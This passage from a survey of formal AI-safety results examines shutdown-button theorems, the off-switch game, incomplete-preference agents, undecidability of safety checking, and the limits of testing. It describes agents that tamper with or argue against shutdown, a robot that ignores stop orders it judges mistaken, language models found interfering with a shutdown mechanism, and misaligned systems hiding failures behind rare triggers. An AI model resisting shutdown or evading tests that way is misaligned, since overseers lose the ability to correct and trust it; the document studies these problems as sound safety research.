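| Patience | It will sometimes accept less now in return for more later | 3 |

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these actions change only the chance of a press. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers to stay on, and to cause one if it prefers to shut down. For example, suppose tampering would cut the chance of a press from 50 per cent to 10. That gives an agent that prefers to stay on a better chance of what it prefers, so by Better Chances it tampers. Even a very slight preference is enough, because tampering has no other effect in this setting.

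An agent might avoid this by having no preference about the button, but the Second Theorem shows that such indifference would be rare. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one. If the long life gets slightly better, the agent prefers it to the original long life and therefore, by Transitivity, to the short one. Thornley's example is an agent that looks for facts and prefers more to fewer. If it can find 0 to 5 facts in either life, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six.

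Under the Third Theorem, a patient agent will make sacrifices to affect whether or when the button is pressed. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind an idle day before it shuts down. It would then give up today's 50 facts to delay shutdown until it has found tomorrow's 101. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also sacrifice more to influence the button press.

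The proofs are sound, and Thornley concludes from them only that designers who want to be sure an agent will not interfere with its shutdown button must be sure that it breaks at least one of the conditions. Backward Induction and Better Chances are poor conditions to break, because an agent without the first could not plan even one step ahead, and an agent without the second could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Designers could instead train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could check whether the dislike was strong enough or covered every method the agent might use. For example, an agent that had learned not to block the button might still talk people out of pressing it.

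The theorems do not show whether an agent will prefer to shut down or stay on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to answer this question in 2023, assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For each such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that favour staying on by swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad objects that training does shape behaviour in new situations. Otherwise, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes would be no less likely to steal an albino one. This objection is convincing for today's models, which generalise well from similar cases, but it doesn't show that they will generalise correctly about shutdown.

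### When accepting correction is inconsistent

Alexander Turner's 2021 post *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* covers changing an agent's behaviour as well as shutting it down. VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence acts as if it maximised expected utility. Continuity rules out goals that matter infinitely more than others. Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two others does not change which of them the agent prefers.

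Suppose a robot is about to paint a room, and its owner is about to set the colour to blue or green. The robot can leave its settings open or lock them first. If it cares only about the final colour and prefers blue, it does better to lock them on blue whenever she is going to choose green, and the reverse holds if it prefers green. To strictly prefer leaving them open whichever colour she is going to choose, it would have to prefer each colour to the other.

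The contradiction depends on the robot caring only about the final colour. If it also cares how the room got that colour, it can consistently prefer "green, as the owner chose" to "blue, with the settings locked". The VNM axioms allow such preferences. The words "can be" in Turner's title are therefore accurate, and the argument does not support the broader claim that corrigible agents must be irrational.

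### The off-switch game

An agent's preferences may change when someone asks it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. One reason for such a change is that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would be bad.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models this idea. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who then decides whether it may act. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

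Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who never errs would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9, and the robot defers. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

0.9(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.9 − 1.1e.

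This exceeds 0.7 only if e is below about 0.18. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot estimates that it will serve her better by never asking.

The robot also has less reason to defer as it grows more confident. If it thinks the action is good with probability 0.99, it defers only to a human who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If a human who errs 10 per cent of the time orders it to stop, it calculates that the action is still good with probability 0.92 and concludes that the order is probably a mistake. It estimates that carrying on is worth 0.75, so it ignores the order if it can. At its original confidence of 0.9, it would have obeyed the same order.

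Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a mistake in a robot's model of human values can remove its reason to obey. For example, if a programmer leaves out the possibility that its action does harm, the robot treats every order to stop as an error. This is a serious problem because people most need an off switch when they have made such a mistake. Carey argues for systems whose obedience depends on one small, checked component instead of a full model of human values.

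Sven Neth gives two further objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, a robot may not value learning what the human thinks. Information that can be obtained without giving anything up never lowers the expected utility of an ideal expected-utility maximiser, but some other decision rules, including some cautious ones, can lead an agent to turn it down. Second, even a robot that values learning may doubt that it will learn the human's actual preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) cites a proof that when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, telling the human more can make the robot less willing to wait.

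The off-switch game avoids Thornley's First Theorem by changing the setting. In the theorem, tampering affects only the chance that the switch is pressed, whereas the human in the game usually presses it when the robot's action is bad, so a robot that disables the switch also takes more bad actions. But the robot obeys only while it thinks the human's judgement is useful.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

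*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, is about agents that learn from repeated interruptions. In their example, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it inside. The robot may learn that going out brings little reward and stay indoors, even though nobody intended to teach it that.

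Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. The Sarsa algorithm estimates each action's value partly from what the robot actually does next, so interruptions lower the estimate. Q-learning instead uses the best action the robot could take next, whether or not someone interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that under suitable conditions it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They also showed how to modify Sarsa to do the same.

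Such an agent violates Backward Induction, one of the conditions in Thornley's theorems, because its estimates ignore future interruptions. It therefore has no reason to keep the button working, and it may start jobs that it won't be allowed to finish. The proof also assumes that interruptions are temporary and that learning resumes afterward, so it does not cover a capable planner facing one permanent shutdown.

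### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up the completeness condition. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Completeness rules this pattern out. Thornley wants agents to have this pattern in their preferences about how long they run. They would prefer some lives to others of the same length, but have no preference between lives of different lengths.

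In a simple choice between a short life and a long one, such an agent picks at random. This sounds dangerous, but real choices are uncertain, and each option gives some chance of every length. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent then compares its options length by length and ignores how likely each length is. Here is a choice for an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average |
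|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips it makes resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether shutdown came early or late. Allowing shutdown does not require the agent to share human values, so this design could serve as a safeguard if other training fails.

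The guarantee holds only if resisting shutdown has some disadvantage for the agent, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case. An agent could still block shutdown by accident. If the best site for a paperclip factory happens to be on top of the shutdown button, the agent will build there. The problem of managing the news also returns, since the agent may gain by building a robot in advance that will resist shutdown only after a particular result. Thornley expects the drawbacks of such schemes to deter the agent from most of them. These agents violate the Independence axiom as well as Completeness.

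Their disregard for shutdown can make them reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works, but only 1 per cent if it steals. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3, but the agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it keeps running. Thornley replies that people can shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. This is reasonable for small thefts, but retraining cannot undo a disaster. Thorstad adds that a perfectly neutral agent would choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long run achieved vastly more. He doubts that the evidence of danger justifies such a loss.

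In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents in this way by lowering the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length and still pursued their goals effectively within each one. In later experiments, four small language models were trained with the same method and then given choices like the one in the table. They became less likely to sacrifice quality for a better chance of running longer, but after training they still did so in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers, far from the "never" of the theorem.

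### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's design rewards an agent for five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The rewards are weighted so that the lower ones can't outweigh the reward for waiting. Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 20 after weighting. By acting at once, the agent could gain at most 12 from truthfulness, 5 from avoiding irreversible effects and 2 from the task. The total of 19 is less than the 20 it would lose, so the agent waits.

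Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent following the best policy always waits, tells the truth and leaves the switch working. If the agent learns these rewards imperfectly, the bound on its probability of failure grows in proportion to the error. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that build other agents.

The agent does not satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because its reward depends directly on whether it waits. Somebody therefore has to define waiting, truth and a working switch correctly. Thornley raised the same difficulty about training agents to dislike tampering. The error in the single-round proof is the largest error across all possible histories, including untested ones. An agent that always waits also achieves little if nobody is there to approve its actions.

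A corrigible agent may also do harm when its overseers are careless. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other, then adds assumptions from Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) to guarantee both. They assume that the human switches the agent off whenever that would be better, and that switching it off does not itself do harm on average.

Nayebi motivates the design with a theorem which assumes that tampering with the reward yields more reward than anything else and that catastrophes yield positive reward. The theorem does not rule out a single reward function that penalises both, so Nayebi goes too far in reading it as showing that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind. In his own solution, the agent also maximises a single number, the weighted sum of five rewards.

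*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes making evading shutdown infinitely worse for an agent than failing at any task. This gives up the Continuity axiom, so that no task reward could be large enough to make evading shutdown worthwhile. But the agent would also refuse any task that raised the chance of evading shutdown by even one in a trillion.

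### What the theorems leave open

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists "uninterruptibility" as unproved in general, with results in both directions under particular assumptions, and that is still right. The negative theorems show that maximising expected utility does not by itself make an agent corrigible. An agent that maximises expected success at an ordinary task will usually have a preference about its off switch, and may act on it. The theorems don't show that corrigibility is impossible, or even that it is incompatible with maximising expected utility, since Nayebi's agent does both within his model. But each way of avoiding the negative results has a drawback, and nobody has shown that any of them works reliably in a highly capable agent.

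It is unclear how well language models fit the theorems. Thornley's agents have stable preferences that do not depend on how a choice is described. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to. The models differed widely, and their behaviour depended on how clearly the instruction was worded and where it appeared. Thorstad notes that the task involved no serious harm, and that in another team's tests clearer instructions removed the resistance.

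This sensitivity to wording suggests that the models lack the settled preferences the theorems assume. But the theorems only give conditions under which an agent will tamper with its off switch, and a model that doesn't meet them may still tamper for other reasons, such as to continue the task it was given. Training may also bring models closer to meeting the conditions. Developers want agents that plan ahead and pursue long tasks consistently, and patience and foresight are among the conditions in Thornley's proofs.

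## Can a program decide whether an AI system is safe?

Before releasing an agent, a developer would like to know whether it will leave its off switch alone and obey other important rules. No program can determine this for every possible agent by reading its code. The proof needs only Turing's result on the halting problem.

### From halting to safety

Suppose a program called HALTS could read any program and its input and always predict correctly whether the program would stop. Someone could then write another program, CONTRARY, which reads a program's code and uses HALTS to predict whether that program stops when given its own code as input. CONTRARY loops forever if HALTS predicts that the program stops, and stops if HALTS predicts that it doesn't. When CONTRARY is given its own code, it does the opposite of what HALTS predicts. This contradicts the assumption that HALTS is always correct,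 so HALTS cannot exist.

A universal safety checker fails for the same reason. Let "unsafe" mean deleting the user's files, and suppose a program called SAFE could determine whether any given program would ever do that.

1. Take any program P and input x. Write a wrapper, W, that runs P on x in a sealed part of memory, where P cannot touch the files. If P stops, W deletes the files.
2. If P runs forever, W never gets as far as deleting anything. W is therefore safe exactly if P never halts.
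3. SAFE's verdict on W would reveal whether P halts on x. Since a computer can write W automatically for any P and x, anyone who had SAFE could build HALTS, which is impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The proof uses a similar wrapper. If a program that silently runs forever lacks the property, W runs P and then, if P halts, imitates a program that has the property. W therefore has the property exactly when P halts. If a program that silently runs forever has the property, W instead imitates a program that lacks it.

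Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a delete command. It also concerns infinite collections of programs. For one particular program, the question "is it safe on every input?" has a single answer, so either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly. The safety of a single system therefore cannot be undecidable in Turing's sense, although people may not know which answer is right, and a given set of axioms may not be enough to prove it.

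### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same wrapper with "harm humans" in place of "delete the files". It defines containment as a control program that stops a machine if it would harm people and otherwise lets it run. Such a control program cannot exist, because it would have to decide whether an arbitrary program does harm.

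This definition is stricter than the word "contained" suggests. A control program that never let the machine run would keep everyone safe, but it would fail the definition because it would also block harmless actions. The theorem rules out a control program that blocks every harmful action and no harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues rightly say that isolating a superintelligence completely would mean giving up its benefits, but many control programs fall between complete isolation and error-free control, and the theorem does not show how much of the benefit would be lost by using a cautious one.

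The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge objected that engineers check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easier to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input, so they argue that methods for checking restricted programs would be useless. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but chooses ones that serve some purpose.

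CSER's answer refutes the impossibility claim, but it is less reassuring now that agents routinely write code and install software from the internet. The agents' developers have never seen much of this code, and attackers may have written some of it. Forbidding agents to run it would make them much less useful. Agents can instead run it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that blocks forbidden operations when a program attempts them. The developer then has to verify the sandbox rather than every program that might run inside it. A sandbox can block harms that a computer can recognise as an operation, such as deleting a file, but not a persuasive lie in an email that the agent is allowed to send.

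### What evidence can establish

In Pérez-Acle's theorem of November 2026, an AI assistant submits programs to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for approving programs and another for refusing them, and a machine must be able to check the evidence for each verdict in finite time. What such evidence can establish depends on the rule.

| Rule | Can evidence expose every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
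|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program ever performs a forbidden operation, running it for long enough will reveal this, but a thousand harmless steps do not rule out a forbidden one at the next step. To test secrecy, the gatekeeper can run the program with two different secrets and compare the reports. But if one report stops early, the program may have leaked something or may just be slow. Similarly, a request that has gone unanswered so far may still be answered later.

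A program that defeats the gatekeeper can be short and easy to read. One of Pérez-Acle's examples checks 4, 6, 8 and so on for an even number that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when the paper appeared. Another program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve it, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, because the program would then find the evidence and be unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe. Such a program exists for every rulebook of this kind, and is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

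However, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list of programs that includes all those it must admit and none that are forbidden. It does not have to judge every program correctly. For example, the eBPF verifier checks extensions to the core of the Linux operating system and admits only those it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. In a test on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, Pérez-Acle's cautious methods reached a verdict on safety for 98.2 per cent and made no errors. They reached a verdict on secrecy for only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose correct answer was known. An agent's programs are much longer, so these figures do not show how many of them a cautious gatekeeper could approve.

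### Systems that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and propose building only systems it does not cover. Developers would start from a few components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This can produce infinitely many systems, each proven to have those properties. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, but an agent that calls the network in a loop may not, so they would add a step counter that forces it to stop.

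Halting alone does not make safety decidable. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program, P, for n steps, misbehaves if P has stopped by then, and otherwise replies "OK". It always halts, but it is safe on every input only if P never halts. The inputs must be limited too. Melo and colleagues' main example meets this condition, because a network that reads exactly L bits has only 2^L possible inputs, and a computer could in principle test each one.

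Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding method, which is to check each output as it appears. A "judge" program examines the output and replaces it with a harmless one if it rejects it. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge's test, whatever the network does. They call writing a judge that recognises aligned behaviour the main practical difficulty, and they say explicitly that guaranteed halting does not solve alignment. The title of the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, is accurate if read as a claim about undecidability, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that alignment itself is solved.

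### Finite but out of reach

Real computers have finite memory, and real language models accept inputs of limited length, so checking them is decidable in principle. Suppose a model reads 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of full-length inputs is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each were a computer that had tested a trillion inputs a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested fewer than 10^110 inputs.

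Clever methods can avoid testing inputs one by one, just as algebra can prove a fact about all numbers at once, but Pérez-Acle proves that no method is both always right and always fast. The proof uses a program with a budget of T steps that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict. Any verdict that arrives in time for the program to act on it is wrong, so a checker that is always right must take roughly as long as running the program. That can be a very long time, since a program with just 100 bits of memory can pass through more than 10^30 states before it repeats itself.

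A trained network does not consult its checker and contradict it, so it might be easier to verify. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues proved that this is still hard in the worst case. They considered networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether such a network can produce an output in a given range, from inputs in a given range, is NP-complete. A simplified version of the proof turns logic puzzles into networks:

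1. The puzzle is to make each of several statements true or false so that m conditions hold, such as "A or B or not C". This is a standard NP-complete problem.
2. Give the network an input between 0 and 1 for each statement, where 1 means true. For the condition above, compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + 1 − c)). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it fails.
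3. For each input a, compute a − max(0, 2a − 1). This penalty is zero if a is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between.
4. Add up the results for the conditions and subtract the penalties. The total can reach m exactly if the puzzle has a solution.

A fast way to check whether any such network's output can reach m would therefore solve all these puzzles quickly. The check is easy once we know which units are switched on, but it is hard in general because there are so many possible patterns, about 10^90 for 300 units.

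Katz and colleagues nonetheless verified networks with 300 units, because their solver could rule out most patterns without examining them. The networks were prototypes for advising drones on how to avoid collisions. One property they checked was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed. Later tools, such as α,β-CROWN, can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters. They typically prove that changing a picture's pixels by less than a certain amount will not alter its label. Each proof covers only slight variations of one picture, so even thousands of them would leave most possible pictures unchecked.

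### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita argues that limiting AI to finite, halting machines does not make alignment verifiable if the AI can turn itself into a different machine. A single finite system can be checked, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. This again follows from the undecidability of halting. If a program stops, its complete run is a finite record, so the statement "no finite record shows program P stopping" holds in all finite structures exactly when P never halts.

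This rules out a universal method, but particular claims about infinitely many finite cases often have proofs. For example, programmers can prove by induction that a sorting program works on lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. By Rice's theorem, for rules of a certain kind, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its safety status will stay the same after one step. Gumbau Mezquita then makes the stronger claim that no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be safe even if the current one is known to be, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have lasting safety certificates.

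The stronger conclusion does not follow, and the paper's own example of such a rule contradicts it. In the example, a program has the desired property if it answers every input, and the rule produces a new version that answers at most one input. Every program with the property loses it at the next step, so an algorithm that always predicts this loss is right whenever the current version has the property. The only hard part is finding out whether the current version has the property, which is already given in the conclusion.

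Some self-modification rules make the next version's safety undecidable even when the current version is safe. For instance, the new version might run a program stored in the old one and misbehave if that program stops. But designers can choose a different rule. A self-driving car could rewrite its route planner forever without breaking the speed limit if a device the planner cannot alter caps its speed. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting self-modification can avoid the theorem, though it makes the system somewhat less able to improve itself.

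The paper also argues that another AI cannot solve the problem by supervising, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. But a supervisor doesn't have to be equally general. If the AI must supply a proof that each change is safe, a small, fixed program can check the proof, since checking a proof is much simpler than finding one. This program will reject some safe changes because the AI can't find proofs for them.

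In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a separate difficulty, the Löbian obstacle, which arises when an AI demands proofs about itself. Suppose an agent acts only after proving from certain axioms that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs to prove that any action the axioms prove safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem of 1955, a consistent system like this can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. The obstacle limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, but people who already accept the axioms, as most mathematicians accept those of arithmetic, can approve the successor without such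 a proof.

### A reported proof that perfect alignment is impossible

In April 2026, *PNAS Nexus* published *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues. Its statement of significance says the research proves that "perfect alignment of agentic AI systems is mathematically unattainable". The paper bases this claim on the halting problem, and a 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, sets out the argument.

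The preprint describes an agent that simulates a program P. The agent's outputs settle if P stops and keep changing if it doesn't, so no algorithm can tell, for every agent, whether its outputs will settle. This is correct, but the preprint then extends the result to "any LLM AI agent", which does not follow. For example, anyone who reads the code of an agent that replies "hello" to everything can tell that its outputs have settled.

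Settling is also different from being aligned. An agent can settle on giving everyone the same dangerous medical advice, and a good agent may keep changing its advice as new research appears. The preprint also claims that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible for the same reason. If that were true, the paper's own remedy would fail, because it relies on a varied population of AI agents that influence one another. At least some of the models in the paper's experiment could be steered. The models held ten ethical debates, in which provocative agents changed the opinions of open models much more often than a human provocateur changed those of commercial models.

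King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) announced the paper by claiming that "perfect AI alignment is mathematically impossible". It added that a sufficiently powerful AI will inevitably explore behaviour that nobody predicted. The halting argument does not show this, because the lack of a general method for predicting behaviour does not mean that any particular system will misbehave. The overstatement was already in the paper. At one point, the announcement comes closer to what the argument could support by saying that perfect "guaranteed" alignment is impossible, though even this would apply only to a method meant to work for every possible agent.

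### What proofs about software deliver

Engineers have proved useful properties of real software, and CSER mentions the verification of an operating system as one success. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification.

Neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's ruled out this proof, because it concerned particular code. A proof can also cover a single property. For example, a developer might prove that a program for opening image files cannot crash with a memory error on any file up to one megabyte. Testing could not establish this without trying every such file. The proof would not cover larger files, other kinds of failure or whether the program displays the images correctly.

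The property also has an exact definition that a proof checker can work with. For example, a memory error occurs when a program reads beyond the end of the space reserved for its data. Nobody has a comparable definition of "aligned". A chatbot proven never to use any word from a list of insults could still be cruel in other words. A better proof tool would not help, because the fault would be in the specification.

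Developers can still specify parts of what they want, especially for the software around a model. They could try to prove that an agent cannot make a payment without a valid approval code, whatever text the model produces. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules about a program's visible actions where possible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. A finite record can confirm that the program published the statement, but not that the statement is true.

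## Can tests on a limited number of inputs show that a system is aligned?

Developers who cannot prove that a chatbot is safe can still test it. They might try 10,000 prompts, a tiny share of those it could receive. How well good results predict the chatbot's behavior on other prompts depends on how the developers chose the 10,000 and on whether the chatbot behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

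### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all systems and all inputs. "Fast" means that the verifier's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. A May 2026 revision is titled *No Certificate for Alignment*.

A verifier can easily have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. One that rejects every system is sound and fast, and one that approves every system is complete and fast. One that checks every pattern of active units in a network can be sound and complete, but it may take too long to be practical.

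The revised version supports the trilemma with two theorems. One builds on the known hardness of verifying neural networks. This is enough for the trilemma by itself if no fast algorithm exists for NP-hard problems, as most computer scientists believe. The other theorem is statistical and does not need that assumption. Its argument has three steps:

1. A fast verifier has time to examine only finitely many inputs.
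2. For any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers on all of them.
3. The verifier therefore reaches the same verdict on both. If it approves them, it is not sound, and if it rejects them, it is not complete.

Agarwal's example uses classifiers that compare a number with a threshold. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different results only for numbers between those thresholds, so tests at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on would not distinguish them.

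### A verifier that reads the parameters

The first step does not follow from Agarwal's definitions. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and measures the verifier's speed against the size of the system's parameters. Such a verifier can read the parameters. The system in the example has only one parameter, the threshold. If any threshold up to 0.05 is acceptable, the verifier can compare the parameter with 0.05 and always be right, although there are infinitely many possible inputs. A single test on the input 0.05 would also be enough, because the two classifiers disagree about it.

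A program can quickly prove a fact about infinitely many inputs without trying any of them, so the March version is wrong to state that the restriction to finitely many inputs "follows from polynomial runtime". One way to prove such a fact is bound propagation. Suppose a unit in a network computes max(0, 2a − b + 1), where a and b can each be anything from 0.5 to 1. Then 2a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the output is at least 1 for every such input. The program uses the bounds for each layer to compute bounds for the next, until it reaches the network's final output.

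Agarwal ran this method on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to check that its output stayed at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The method certified regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, each containing infinitely many inputs, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64 per cent or more. Agarwal attributes the shortfall to a gap that the paper's theory guarantees, but no gap is guaranteed for this network. Its 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is a linear function within each piece, so a computer could check them all almost instantly. The network was also only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of points, so its output may fall below 0.5 in part of the square.

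The statistical theorem does not cover verifiers that read parameters. If it did, its three steps about untested inputs would prove P ≠ NP, the claim that no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, and they cannot do that. Such an algorithm would give a sound, complete and fast verifier for simple rules about standard networks, so a theorem that excluded this verifier would also prove that the algorithm does not exist.

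The May revision does not answer this objection, but it drops another argument from the March version, that two networks with identical outputs could differ in alignment because of their internal arrangement. That argument contradicted the paper's requirement that alignment depend only on what a system computes.

The statistical theorem is correct for a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs, if the possible systems are varied enough. For example, a misaligned system might match an aligned one except on prompts that contain a particular 20-digit number. No finite set of tests excludes every system of this kind, and more computing power does not help. Großmann cites the result in roughly this form, as a limit on what finite observations can certify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* reaches a similar trilemma from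 undecidability and computational complexity, so it does not depend on the faulty step. There are also cryptographic limits on what efficient tests and filters can catch. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows this for filters.

### The rule of three

Tests that cannot rule out every failure can still be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If a system fails at a rate p, its chance of passing all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. When p is 3/n, this is about e^−3, or 5 per cent. After n tests without a failure, 3/n is therefore the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the method, not the probability that the rate is below 3/n.

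So 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000 uses, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be zero. Drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI safety tests. The table gives the chance that a model with the failure rate on the left passes every test. The smallest test set is the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

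| True failure rate | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Passing even a small set of tests is good evidence against common failures, so Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. But testing cannot rule out very rare failures at a reasonable cost. To show that a model fails less than once in a billion uses, a developer would need to run about three billion tests without a failure.

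Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts would break 90 per cent of unsafe models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break a model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get equally strong evidence that a model fails once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. The 90 and 10 per cent figures are illustrative. To measure how often it breaks unsafe models, the team has to try to break models already known to be unsafe, which few developers report doing.

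Developers can also learn more from each prompt by estimating the probability that it will produce a bad answer, instead of just recording whether it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and found that the highest probability rose predictably as they tried more prompts. They could extend this trend to forecast failures across up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecast depends on the trend continuing, and it would probably miss a failure triggered only by one 20-digit number.

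### Testing on the right inputs

The 3/n limit assumes independent tests, but test sets often contain many versions of the same prompt. A model that handles one version is likely to handle the others, so each adds little. If prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

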